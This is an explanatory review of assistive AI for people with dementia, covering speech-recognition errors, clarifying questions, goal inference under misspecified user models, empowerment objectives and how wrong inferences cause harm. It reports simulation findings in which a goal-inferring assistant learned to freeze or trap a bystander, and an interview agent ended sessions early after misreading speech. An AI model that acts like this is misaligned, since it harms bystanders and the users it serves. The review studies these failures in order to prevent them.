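A test of the idea used 21,000 questions, each cut off before its final name or detail. Question-answering software answered 46.4 per cent correctly when given the complete questions, and 45.6 per cent when given the cut-off questions followed by their missing endings. When a language model guessed the endings instead, the figure fell to between 11 and 15 per cent. One model completed "Who was the father of" with "Sigmund Freud", although the original question was about Queen Elizabeth II.

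Larger language models can also write suitable clarification questions, but they need a few examples. With them, GPT-4 chose a question word that human volunteers had also used, such as "who" or "where", in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent without them.

These tests were simulations in which the missing end of the sentence was always supplied correctly. A woman who can't recall the word "tablets" may not recall it any faster when a machine asks for it, and the question may make her forget the rest of her sentence. Addlesee and Eshghi acknowledge that only a user study can show whether the method helps people with dementia.

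### Recognition errors and dementia

Cohn and colleagues measured how well software transcribes the speech of people with cognitive impairment. They used recordings of 83 older adults reading 29 Alexa commands aloud. Of these adults, 30 had no impairment, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. Two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed each recording. The researchers compared these transcripts with human ones to calculate the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

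The average was about 12 per cent for people with no impairment, 14 per cent for those with mild cognitive impairment and 32 per cent for those with dementia. The difference between the first two figures was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap for dementia remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, race, education and experience with voice technology.

The gap was largest for smart-home commands, such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on", while the error rate for reminders was roughly the same in all three groups. This may be partly because many smart-home commands are very short. In "Alexa, play jazz", one wrong word gives an error rate of 33 per cent. The gap affects commands that could spare someone with poor balance a walk to the light switch.

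The larger version of Whisper, which has about three times as many parameters as the smaller one, made fewer errors for everyone, and errors fell most for people with dementia. Both versions can run on a laptop, so a user's recordings need not leave the home.

The people with dementia spoke more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch, and their voices had more shimmer, a rapid variation in loudness. Errors were more frequent when speech was quiet, had more shimmer or contained fewer pauses. The last result is surprising because other studies link dementia with more pausing. Cohn and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have left too short a gap after "Alexa". If so, the same person could pause too briefly after the wake word and too long in the middle of a request.

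Error rates would probably be higher at home. The participants read from a script, and Whisper transcribes read speech more accurately than spontaneous speech. The analysis also excluded four people with severe impairment and any recording in which the speaker went off task. The mild-impairment group was defined by a screening score, which may have hidden a real difference from the unimpaired group. On the other hand, neither version of Whisper tested was the largest available, and a larger one might have made fewer errors.

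Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, tested newer recognisers on 208 German speakers recorded at nine memory clinics. Whisper's large-v3 version had these word error rates:

| Task | No impairment | Mild cognitive impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| Describing a picture | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Retelling the story from memory | 10.8% | 17.7% | 25.2% |

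The newer version still makes roughly two to three times as many errors for people with dementia as for healthy speakers. Here mild impairment also raises the error rate, even in reading. Nvidia's Parakeet did slightly better than Whisper when people with dementia read aloud, with an error rate of 14.0 per cent, but much worse when they retold the story, at 37.4 per cent. A builder who tests only with read commands could therefore choose the wrong recogniser. Braun and colleagues recorded their speakers on tablet computers in quiet rooms, and the tasks were memory and language tests, so the error rates in the table can't be used to predict how well a kitchen device would handle requests.

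Word error rate also gives every word the same weight. If "turn off the bedroom light" becomes "turn off a bedroom light", the mistake is harmless. If it becomes "turn on the bedroom light", the error rate is the same and the assistant does the opposite of what the user wanted.

Software can infer the goal by treating the transcript as evidence, as Gopinath and colleagues did with the breath commands. Suppose a man with dysarthria says something that the recogniser transcribes as "TV". In earlier recordings, it transcribed his "tea" as "TV" two times in ten and his "TV" correctly nine times in ten. At this hour he asks for tea four times as often as for television, so the priors are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for tea and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for television. The probability that he wants tea is 0.16 ÷ 0.34, or 47 per cent, which is too close to even for the software to determine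 which he wants.

The calibration could use a short list of phrases that the user reads aloud at the start. Cohn and colleagues recommend this for adapting the recogniser itself, and they advise repeating it because speech changes as dementia progresses. They also suggest that the user or a carer could listen to the recordings later and correct doubtful transcripts, since people often miss such errors during a conversation. The user would decide whether a carer may hear them. The study by Cohn and colleagues did not test these proposals.

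### Classifying the request and collecting its details

Software can transcribe every word correctly and still misinterpret the request. In the interviews by Breithaupt and colleagues, the agent ended 7 of the 30 sessions early because it mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. A patient saying that he "had to stop" driving might trigger such a mistake. Asking "Would you like to end the interview?" would have given those patients a chance to continue.

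Software can classify a request correctly and still have too little information to act on it. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish three reasons for this. "Pick up the apple" is ambiguous if there are several apples. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because it doesn't specify how clean the table must be. A robot sent to fetch a toy car from under a table is uncertain if it cannot see whether the car is there. These problems need different remedies. The robot can look for the car from a better angle without bothering the user, but a better view of the apples won't show which one the user meant.

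AI-Care, a research prototype for people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, asks follow-up questions when a request is incomplete. Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built it on top of a website where people with dementia and their relatives share calendars and to-do lists. Adding an event on the website takes several clicks, but AI-Care lets users do it by talking or typing.

AI-Care first classifies the request, for example as a new calendar entry, and loads the user's records. It then runs a safety check, which can reject a request that conflicts with a known allergy. Each kind of action has a list of required details, and fixed rules extract them from what the user has said. If a detail is missing, AI-Care asks for it. If the user wants to change an appointment and several entries match, it shows them in a numbered list. If the user gives a new time that contradicts an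 earlier one, it points out the conflict. A small program carries out the action only after all the required details are present and one more check has been run.

If the woman in the kitchen asked for a reminder "after tea", a rule requiring a clock time would make the system ask when she meant. AI-Care sets no strict time limit for her answer. If she asks about something else first, it sets the unfinished reminder aside and returns to it with a question. Afterwards it tells her in plain language what it has done and keeps a log that her carer can check.

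Carers maintain a separate record of the woman's medicines and allergies. AI-Care can read this record, so it does not have to rely on a language model's memory for medical facts. It cannot change the record, so a misheard sentence cannot alter a dose, but the woman also cannot correct outdated information by telling AI-Care.

The fixed rules can check whether a request is complete, but not whether it is what the user wanted. "After three" would pass because it supplies a time. AI-Care transcribes speech with Whisper and uses keywords to decide whether a calendar change is an update or a deletion, so one wrong word could delete an appointment. The spoken confirmation gives the user a chance to notice the mistake, if she remembers what she asked for.

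Yadav and colleagues tested the prototype with four women who had mild to moderate dementia and an average age of 84. The women had already used the underlying website for four weeks. The researchers asked each woman to create a to-do item, add something to her calendar and check her list of allergies. They report that the women could complete these tasks by conversation. On scales from 1 to 5, the women rated the prototype on average 4 for trustworthiness and 4.5 for competence, and all four wanted the feature added to the website.

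A test with four users can reveal an obvious fault in a design, but it cannot show that the design is reliable. Even if the system failed half of all users, there would be about a 6 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of picking four people for whom it worked. The researchers report no error rates and no comparison with the ordinary menus. They also gave the women set tasks, so they knew what each user was supposed to want, which a system at home would have to work out.

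Commercial assistants accept a wider range of requests. Cohn and colleagues studied commands that have Alexa set alarms and reminders, keep a shopping list, play music, find a phone, control lights and show the view from a kitchen camera. Even the simplest of these is important to some people. Addlesee and Eshghi describe a care-home resident with multiple sclerosis who used Alexa to turn off the bedroom light without calling a carer. The resident said this was the first personal autonomy they had regained since diagnosis.

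They also report that Google's Euphonia and Relate projects aim to improve recognition of non-standard speech. But in early 2024 they found that dementia-friendly features still relied on off-the-shelf speech processing, and that commercial assistants made users repeat the whole of an interrupted request. Products change quickly, so anyone choosing an assistant now should try it with the person who will use it, in their own words and with their usual pauses.

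### Using past requests to interpret a new one

A question such as "What would you like help with?" can be hard for someone with a poor memory to answer. A system that knows the user's habits can offer likely answers instead. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) presents a method for doing this when someone makes an unclear request such as "help me with the laundry".

The robot uses its camera to observe what the user does. A model that handles images and text rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, including lifting, reaching overhead, bending down and remembering. Tasks the user does alone count as examples of what she prefers to do herself, and tasks she gives the robot count as examples of what she wants help with. A simple statistical model learns from the past seven days of examples which demands go with a request for help.

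When an unclear request arrives, the system generates ten tasks that the user might mean. It gives each a relevance score, based on the scene, her recent activities and her last five requests, and a preference score from the statistical model:

overall score = relevance × preference

If the user rarely bends down, picking up a sock might score 0.6 for relevance and 0.9 for preference, or 0.54 overall. Pressing the start button might score 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for preference, or 0.27 overall. The robot would rank the sock first. In the home tests, it asked about the two highest-scoring tasks and let the user choose.

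The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but the relevance score is a language model's rating, not a measured probability. A designer can therefore use the overall score to rank the options, but not to estimate how likely the top one is to be right.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested the method on videos of three staged patterns of behaviour. In one, the user asked for help with high shelves, in another with anything that required bending, and in the third with heavy lifting. All three ended with the same request about the laundry. The system most often offered to take a garment down from the dryer after the high-shelf pattern, pick up a sock after the bending pattern and fetch the detergent after the heavy-lifting pattern. At least one of its top two suggestions fitted both the pattern and the task in 29 of 30 trials.

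The suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds on average to generate, long enough for someone with dementia to forget having asked. With a faster setting, they took 20 to 24 seconds, and 25 of 30 trials succeeded. Without the preference score, both of the top two suggestions failed to match the user's pattern in 7 of 10 trials with high shelves and 6 of 10 with heavy lifting.

The research team judged whether suggestions were suitable by checking them against the pattern they had staged. The result therefore shows that the system can follow a person's history, but not that the person wanted what it offered. Aliasghari and Nejat leave that question to future user studies.

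In their office experiment, a researcher playing a receptionist asked the robot to make an announcement but did not name a classroom. After a session in which the receptionist had delegated tasks that involved long walks, the robot made the announcement in a distant classroom. This choice matched the earlier requests, but how far the receptionist likes to walk does not determine which class needs to hear an announcement.

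Habits can mislead the system in care as well. A woman with dementia may struggle to reach the tea tin because she has forgotten that the robot can help, and the system would record this as a preference for doing it alone. If she accepts help with the tin while her shoulder is sore, this becomes a new training example and makes similar offers more likely. The seven-day limit lets old habits fade, but the robot may keep offering unneeded help for several days after her shoulder recovers.

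Relying on a count of past requests carries the same risk. A robot that makes tea every afternoon because its user usually wants it will be wrong whenever she has come for her tablets. When the robot asks whether she wants tea or her tablets, her history is a good reason to mention tea first. She also needs an easy way to answer "neither", because someone who finds it hard to put a request into words may accept whatever the robot suggests.

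## What happens when the user model is wrong

A system can record every word and step correctly and still infer the wrong goal because its user model does not match how the person really behaves. Engineers call this mismatch *misspecification*. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since no formula fully describes how a person acts, so builders need to know how much a given error in the user model distorts the inferred goal and whether the system will show any sign of the error.

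### An odd goal or a poor plan

Suppose the woman's daughter swapped the tea and the tablets while tidying the cupboard yesterday, so the tea is now on the left and the tablets are on the right. The woman wants tea but has forgotten the change, and she steps to the right. Software with β = 2 can explain this in two ways. She may want tablets and know the new layout, or want tea and remember the old one. Her step has a probability of 0.88 under either explanation, and every further step to the right would also be equally likely under both. The software cannot tell which explanation is correct by watching her walk, so its answer depends on what the designer assumed about her memory.

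Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this problem. They divide the causes of behaviour into a *reward function*, which scores how much the person wants each outcome, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and lapses. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour. More observation would not help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

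An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she is doing at every moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and always fails.

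Some explanations of a person's behaviour need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases and how strong they are, so it is probably longer. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. A program that describes a woman who wants her tablets and tries to get them is about as long as one that describes a woman who dreads them and always does the opposite of what would help her avoid them.

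The argument about simplicity has two weak points. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture with qualitative support. Neither affects the basic result that, for any goal and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal.

Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would let software infer the rest from enough data. One candidate is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. In the noisily rational model, this means β is above zero, which rules out a person who always acts against her own goals.

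Another assumption is that people usually answer truthfully when asked what they want. The woman's answer is also behaviour that has to be explained, but assuming she is truthful is often safer than making an assumption about her steps. The swapped cupboard shows how a reasonable assumption can fail in a particular place and time, because she usually gets what she wants but reliably steps the wrong way at this cupboard this week.

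### How much damage a small error can do

A builder who makes sensible assumptions will still get some details wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much such errors affect the inferred reward. Their software chooses the reward function under which the recorded actions are most likely. They measure the error in the user model by its *divergence* from the user, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones.

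The first result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a joystick. For any user model and any recording, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose reward the software gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

Hong and colleagues construct this person to behave as the model predicts, except that if she has one particular reward function, she is far more likely than the model assumes to choose the exact joystick angles in the recording. Those angles cover so little of the joystick's range that the overall divergence stays tiny, but they are the only ones the software receives. The researchers consider such a person unlikely because her bias has to match the recording. A milder case would be someone whose muscle pulls the joystick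 to one angle only when she reaches for the top shelf.

Their second result is more hopeful. Under two assumptions, the error has a limit:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the user model and the user

The constant c is larger when the person's actions change more sharply with what she wants. If a better user model halves the divergence, it also halves the limit on the squared error.

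One assumption is that a single reward function fits the recording best. The other, *strong log-concavity*, means roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as a want grows stronger, it cannot become attractive again as the want grows further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because she starts to like chocolate even more. The researchers give a counterexample, a small maze in which moving up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not in between.

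In tests with simulated people, small errors in the user model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The simulated people overestimated their control over events, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. The researchers then recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the user model from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of these players, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved.

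### Whether the assumptions hold in care

A user with dementia can violate both assumptions. While she crosses the kitchen, her steps are equally consistent with wanting tea and wanting her tablets, so no single reward fits best. Log-concavity can also fail if her preferences lie on a scale from wanting only tablets to wanting only tea, and she goes straight to the cupboard at either end but stays in her chair, undecided, in the middle. Walking to the cupboard is then likely at both ends and unlikely between them, which log-concavity rules out.

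A fluctuating condition causes a different problem, because the result compares the user model with one fixed pattern of behaviour. Suppose a man with a tremor pushes the joystick the right way 88 per cent of the time in the morning and 62 per cent in the evening. A single setting fitted to the whole day would assume 75 per cent, or a β of about 1.1. If the software starts with a probability of 0.3 that he wants a particular object, two pushes towards it in the evening will raise its estimate to 0.80, although the correct figure is 0.54. In the morning the correct figure after two pushes is 0.96, so the robot will be too hesitant then.

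The limit also applies to an average over many possible recordings, so it gives no guarantee about a single afternoon's recording. The ten players came from the researchers' own laboratory. The imitation combined all ten, so the test did not measure how well a model fits any one of them. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the limit when its conditions don't hold may get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

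Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They argue that most real cases have no unique best-fitting reward, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. They also reject Hong and colleagues' measure of error. A reward function that gives tea 0.01 and tablets 0 is numerically close to one that gives tea 0 and tablets 0.01, but a robot would act on them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate's own measure is zero only when two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. By this measure, they find that a very mild error in the user model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

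The type of error matters too. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the noisily rational model tolerates many kinds of misspecification, while a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. But no standard model tolerates a wrong assumption about the results of actions or how heavily the person discounts the future. A robot could make the first error with a woman who expects a stuck drawer to open, and the second with a woman who thinks only about the next minute.

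These papers' findings differ partly because their tasks differ. Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that cover large sets of reward functions, whereas the software in Hong and colleagues' experiments had to estimate only one number at a time, such as the position of the landing pad. Working out whether the woman wants tea or her tablets is closer to Hong and colleagues' easier task, as long as her real goal is on the system's list. Moving to a new place makes the task harder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a reward learned with the noisily rational model has little ambiguity as long as the software uses it in the environment where it learned it. A system that has learned what the woman wants in her own kitchen therefore needs new checks if she moves to her daughter's house.

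### Getting the kind of mistake right

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the effects of different biases. They used simulated people because nobody can directly check what a real person wants, and inferring it would itself require a user model. They changed one part of the standard planning equation at a time to produce simulated people who were too optimistic, overestimated their control, remembered only the best moment of an experience, or looked only a few steps ahead.

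When the software treated these biased people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The swapped cupboard shows how this can happen. Suppose the prior for tea is 0.7, the woman wants tea, and she takes two steps to the right because she remembers the old layout. With β = 2, the software would reach these beliefs:

| What the software assumes | Belief that she wants tea |
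|---|---|
| Nothing (it keeps the prior) | 0.70 |
| She knows the new layout | 0.04 |
| 50 per cent chance that she remembers the old layout | 0.70 |
| 80 per cent chance that she remembers the old layout | 0.90 |
| She certainly remembers the old layout | 0.99 |

If a user remembers an old layout, software that assumes she knows the new one becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. Allowing for an outdated memory prevents this, even if the designer sets its probability too low. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that in many of their simulations, software that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than software that assumed noisy rationality. Software that recognised that a person planned only for the short term, but used the wrong formula for this, also did better. A designer should therefore find out what kind of mistakes a user makes before estimating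 exactly how often they happen.

A bias can even make goals easier to infer. Suppose the woman needs her reading glasses to find either the tea or the tablets. A careful planner would fetch the glasses first whichever she wanted, but someone who thinks one step ahead would reach for the tea or the tablets and reveal her goal. Chan and colleagues found this effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whatever their preferences, so the software learned practically nothing about them. When drivers planned three steps ahead, the software gained about half the information it needed to identify their preferences with certainty. But the software needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it, and the researchers have not shown that anyone can build one for a real person.

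### Options the person did not have

A user model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper packet will infer that she likes bright packaging and high prices.

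People in care often cannot reach an option that the software treats as available. Suppose the biscuits are on the counter and the fruit is on a high shelf that the woman cannot reach. The software starts with a probability of 0.5 that she prefers biscuits. She takes a biscuit on two days running. With β = 2, the probability rises to 0.88 after the first day and 0.98 after the second. If the software had accounted for the fruit being out of reach, the probability would have stayed at 0.5, because she would have taken a biscuit whichever she preferred.

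Freedman and colleagues simulated robots in four grid-shaped worlds and measured how much worse a robot did with a wrong list of a person's options than with the right one. When the list contained everything the person could do, plus a better option she did not have, the average loss was 0.23. When the list included the better option but omitted something she could do, the average loss rose to 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. Most wrong lists did no harm, since the median loss was zero for every type of error, but a few did a great deal.

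The worst cases arise when the person picks the option they like least on the robot's list. Suppose a woman can only eat stale bread or go without lunch, but the robot's list of her options is stale bread, soup and fruit. When she eats the bread, the robot infers that she prefers it to soup and fruit, although she likes both better. If the list included going without lunch, the robot could also infer that she likes that even less than stale bread.

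Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards a long list of options, and that robots could check doubtful ones with the person. But a longer list would not solve the problem of the high shelf. The designer also has to record what each user can reach, see and remember.

### Signs that the user model is wrong

The clearest sign that the user model is wrong is an action to which it gives zero probability. Freedman and colleagues argue that the robot should then return to a safe basic behaviour. The noisily rational model, though, gives every action some probability, and Bayes' rule can then hide a poor fit. Its final step divides each goal's score by the total for all goals, which can make one goal look likely even if all of them explain the behaviour badly. The software should therefore record the total before dividing, because an unusually low total can indicate a poor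 fit.

Suppose the woman takes ten steps at the cupboard, alternating between right and left. With β = 2, the user model gives this sequence a probability of about 1 in 78,000, whichever goal it assumes. Treating each step as a coin toss would give a probability of 1 in 1,024, about 77 times as high. The user model is probably wrong about how reliably she moves, or her goal is not on its list.

Over the same ten steps, the probability of tablets rises from 0.30 to 0.76 with each step to the right and falls back with each step to the left, so the inferred goal changes every time. One lasting change could mean she has changed her mind, but repeated changes suggest that β is too high or that the real goal is missing from the model.

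Corrections from the user are a third sign, especially if they cluster:

| Where corrections cluster | Possible fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| At one time of day | The user's movement or attention varies | Whether each period needs its own setting |
| Around one shelf or object | The user cannot reach it, or someone has moved it | The layout and the list of options |
| After one inferred goal | Its prior is too high, or a similar goal is missing | The list of goals and their priors |

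The checks for flips and clusters follow from how the calculations work, and a builder should test them on recordings before relying on them. None of the three checks is enough alone. At the swapped cupboard, the woman's two firm steps fit the tablets well and the belief rises steadily, so the first two checks detect nothing wrong. The only sign would be a correction, such as putting the tablet box back, and a person with dementia may not notice that one is needed.

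### Recalibrating to one person

If these checks suggest a fault, the designer can refit the user model to the individual, using tasks with a known goal such as "Please get the blue cup". If the software instead learned from everyday actions and used its own inferences as the true goals, it would be trained on its wrong inferences as if they were correct.

The designer first needs to find out what kind of errors the person makes. She may slip equally often in every direction, drift to one side, go to where things used to be, or forget the request halfway through. The designer can then estimate how often she makes them. If she moves the right way in 15 of 20 attempts, her success rate is 75 per cent. For a choice between two moves worth 1 and 0, β is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, here 0.75 ÷ 0.25, which gives 1.1. But with only 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be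 anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent, which corresponds to a β between 0 and 2.2.

More attempts would narrow this range but tire the person. One compromise is to start with a general model and give the personal one more weight as recordings accumulate. Hong and colleagues similarly blended two models when they moved from the near-perfect pilot to the real players, although they did it to study errors, not to calibrate a system for an individual.

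The designer should keep back some recordings and test whether the new model predicts them better than the old one. If the person's condition fluctuates, the tasks need to cover good and bad periods, with separate settings if the results differ. If a woman with dementia forgets the blue cup on her way to the cupboard and looks for biscuits instead, the software will record an error in fetching the cup, even though she was moving competently towards something else. Someone who knows her should watch the session and mark such attempts as doubtful.

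### Preserving options instead of inferring a goal

Some researchers propose to avoid goal inference altogether. A robot could try to increase the user's *empowerment*, the influence that her actions have on what happens next. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it by how much her current action reveals about the future:

empowerment = average of log₂[P(later situation | her action) ÷ P(later situation)]

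Suppose the woman is equally likely to reach left for the tea or right for the tablets, but a chair blocks the cupboard. She gets nothing whichever way she reaches, so her empowerment is log₂(1), or 0 bits. The robot can help by moving the chair, without inferring which of the two she wants. Each action then leads to a different result, and each result has a probability of one half before she acts, so her empowerment rises to log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or 1 bit.

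Myers and colleagues add up this quantity over time, giving less weight to the distant future. Their software learns to predict later situations with and without information about the person's latest action, and the difference between the two predictions becomes the robot's reward. They tested it with simulated people in a grid full of obstacles and in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, it averaged 91 points. A method that inferred the person's reward averaged 39, which was worse than the 69 averaged by an assistant that moved at random.

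The researchers also prove that higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward a person obtains, if the calculation looks far enough ahead. But the proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, that she is equally likely to want any possible situation, and that every situation remains reachable. The last assumption fails once she has swallowed a tablet, because she can't undo it. The software doesn't need a model of her goals, but it must observe her actions, and the formula treats an involuntary jerk of the joystick the same as an intended push. A robot that tried to increase the effect of all her actions could therefore amplify a tremor.

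More options are not always better for her, either. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with a person's goal, as when a family decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of holiday. In the kitchen, an unlocked tablet box gives the woman more options than a locked one, including taking a second dose. If she wants to sit quietly for an hour, a robot that keeps bringing her walking frame would increase her options but annoy her.

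Her options may also come at someone else's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, an assistant and a bystander in 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant moved at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence:

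| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. In the last two, the assistant that inferred goals did more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, so it learned to freeze the bystander. In other layouts, assistants parked on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or left the bystander trapped in a corner because clearing the way would not help the user. A random assistant might have cleared the way by accident, so some of the measured loss comes from the trained assistant's failure to help.

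In a preliminary test, the researchers trained an assistant to increase the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user achieved less. The designer also has to choose how much weight to give each person, and Yang and colleagues found no objective way to set these weights. When a user and a caregiver want different things, that choice raises questions of consent.

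These grids are much simpler than a home, where a bystander can complain, push the robot aside or switch it off. But the blocking requires only a narrow space and a robot that takes account of just one person. If the woman's husband uses a wheelchair, a robot waiting beside the cupboard to help her could shut him out of the kitchen, whether it was trained to infer her goal or to keep her options open.

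Empowerment is therefore a poor choice as the only objective in a shared home with medicines in it. It is more useful as a second test when the system assigns similar probabilities to different goals. If the user is about equally likely to want tea or tablets, moving a chair away from the cupboard helps with both, and the robot can put it back if the husband needs the space.

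## How a mistaken inference becomes harm

A robot's mistaken inference causes harm only if the robot acts on it, or fails to act when someone needs help. Suppose a woman is reaching for her tablets and the robot infers that she wants tea. Nothing happens if the robot stays where it is, but if it drives to the kettle, it may cross the floor as she steps back from the cupboard. Even then, she may see it in time, or bump into it without falling. Harm therefore requires a wrong inference, an action or omission that follows from it, a person exposed to the result, and an injury or loss.

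### Estimating the risk

A designer can estimate the risk of a fall by multiplying the probabilities of these steps:

risk per inference = P(wrong inference) × P(robot moves | wrong inference) × P(she is in its path | robot moves) × P(she falls | she is in its path)

Suppose that on a good day the robot infers the wrong goal one time in ten and moves in half of those cases. One in five of those movements crosses the user's path, and one in fifty of those crossings causes a fall. The risk of a fall per inference is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.0002. At ten inferences a day, the user would fall about once in 500 days.

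These probabilities tend to rise together, because tiredness makes her movements harder to interpret and worsens her balance. Suppose one day in five is a bad day, when the robot is wrong three times in ten and she falls in one encounter in ten. The risk of a fall per inference on a bad day is 0.003, fifteen times the risk on a good day, and over all days she would fall about once in 130 days. A designer who averaged each probability over all days before multiplying would expect a fall about once in 200 days.

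The formula also shows how to reduce the risk without improving goal inference. If the robot never enters the space between the woman and her chair, she will rarely be in its path, whatever it infers.

Omissions are harder to catch. A robot that wrongly infers that someone needs no help does nothing unusual, so nobody has a reason to check on it.

### Six examples

The table gives constructed examples, not reports of incidents.

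| What the system does | Wrong inference | Possible harm | Can someone undo it? | Who could notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the wrong object | He wants the mug on the left (it holds hot coffee, and he wants water) | A burn, or a dose of the wrong medicine | Yes, until he spills or swallows it | The user, if he can see and recognise the object |
| Moves near an unsteady person | She is going to the sofa, so the way to the kettle is clear | A fall and a broken bone | No | The user, for a second or so, or a relative within reach of a stop button |
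| Offers food at the wrong moment | Her open mouth means she is ready to eat (she is about to cough) | Choking | Only with immediate help | A carer beside her, since she may be unable to call out |
| Treats a call for help as small talk | "I can't get up today" is a remark about her mood | Late treatment after a fall | No, the lost time is gone | Often nobody until the next visit or phone call |
| Raises a false alarm | She has fallen (she is on the floor looking for a slipper) | Fright, a forced door, and less attention to the next alarm | Mostly, if someone cancels the call | The user, if the system asks before it calls |
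| Records private speech | She is talking to the assistant (she is talking to her daughter) | Loss of privacy | Partly, since deleting a recording does not make a listener forget it | Anyone in the room, if a light shows that it is recording |

For each action, a designer can compare how long someone needs to notice a mistake with how long the mistake takes to become irreversible. Someone holding a mug may have several seconds to look into it before drinking, but someone whose mouth is already closing on a spoon has much less time. In dementia care, the person best placed to notice the mistake is often the one whose behaviour misled the system, so a design that relies on that person to correct it is weak.

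Some physical dangers have nothing to do with inference. The Los Angeles Times notes that a humanoid robot could injure people with limited mobility by tripping and falling.

*Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?* recounts a test in which four early voice assistants, Cortana, Google Now, Siri and Samsung's S Voice, did not consistently recognise even statements as plain as "My head hurts" or "I am being abused" as signs of a problem. According to Stanford HAI, some assistants referred the speaker to a suicide or sexual assault hotline, while others did not recognise the problem. Those assistants are now old, but "I can't get up today" would be a harder test for a new one, because the speaker could be complaining about a dull morning or calling for help after a fall.

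### When the inferred goal is right

Now suppose the robot correctly infers that the woman wants to take today's tablets and brings them to her. She has forgotten that she already took them at noon, so the robot helps her take a second dose. Better goal inference would not have prevented this, because the robot was right about her goal.

As well as her goal, the robot therefore needs information about which tablets she takes, when she last took them, how far apart the doses should be, and whether her doctor has changed the prescription. It can infer almost none of this from her steps towards the cupboard.

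A tablet box that records each opening would help, but it can also mislead. Suppose she takes her noon dose on eight days out of ten. When she takes it, the box records an opening 95 per cent of the time, because she occasionally uses a spare packet. When she does not take it, she still opens the box 10 per cent of the time and then puts the tablets down. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Record at noon | Probability that she took the dose |
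|---|---|
| The box opened | 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.97 |
| The box stayed shut | 0.8 × 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.18 |

A robot that treated the closed box as proof of a missed dose would risk giving her a second dose about 18 times in 100. An extra dose may be harmless or dangerous, depending on the medicine. Missing a dose can also be harmful, so refusing whenever there is any doubt is not safe either.

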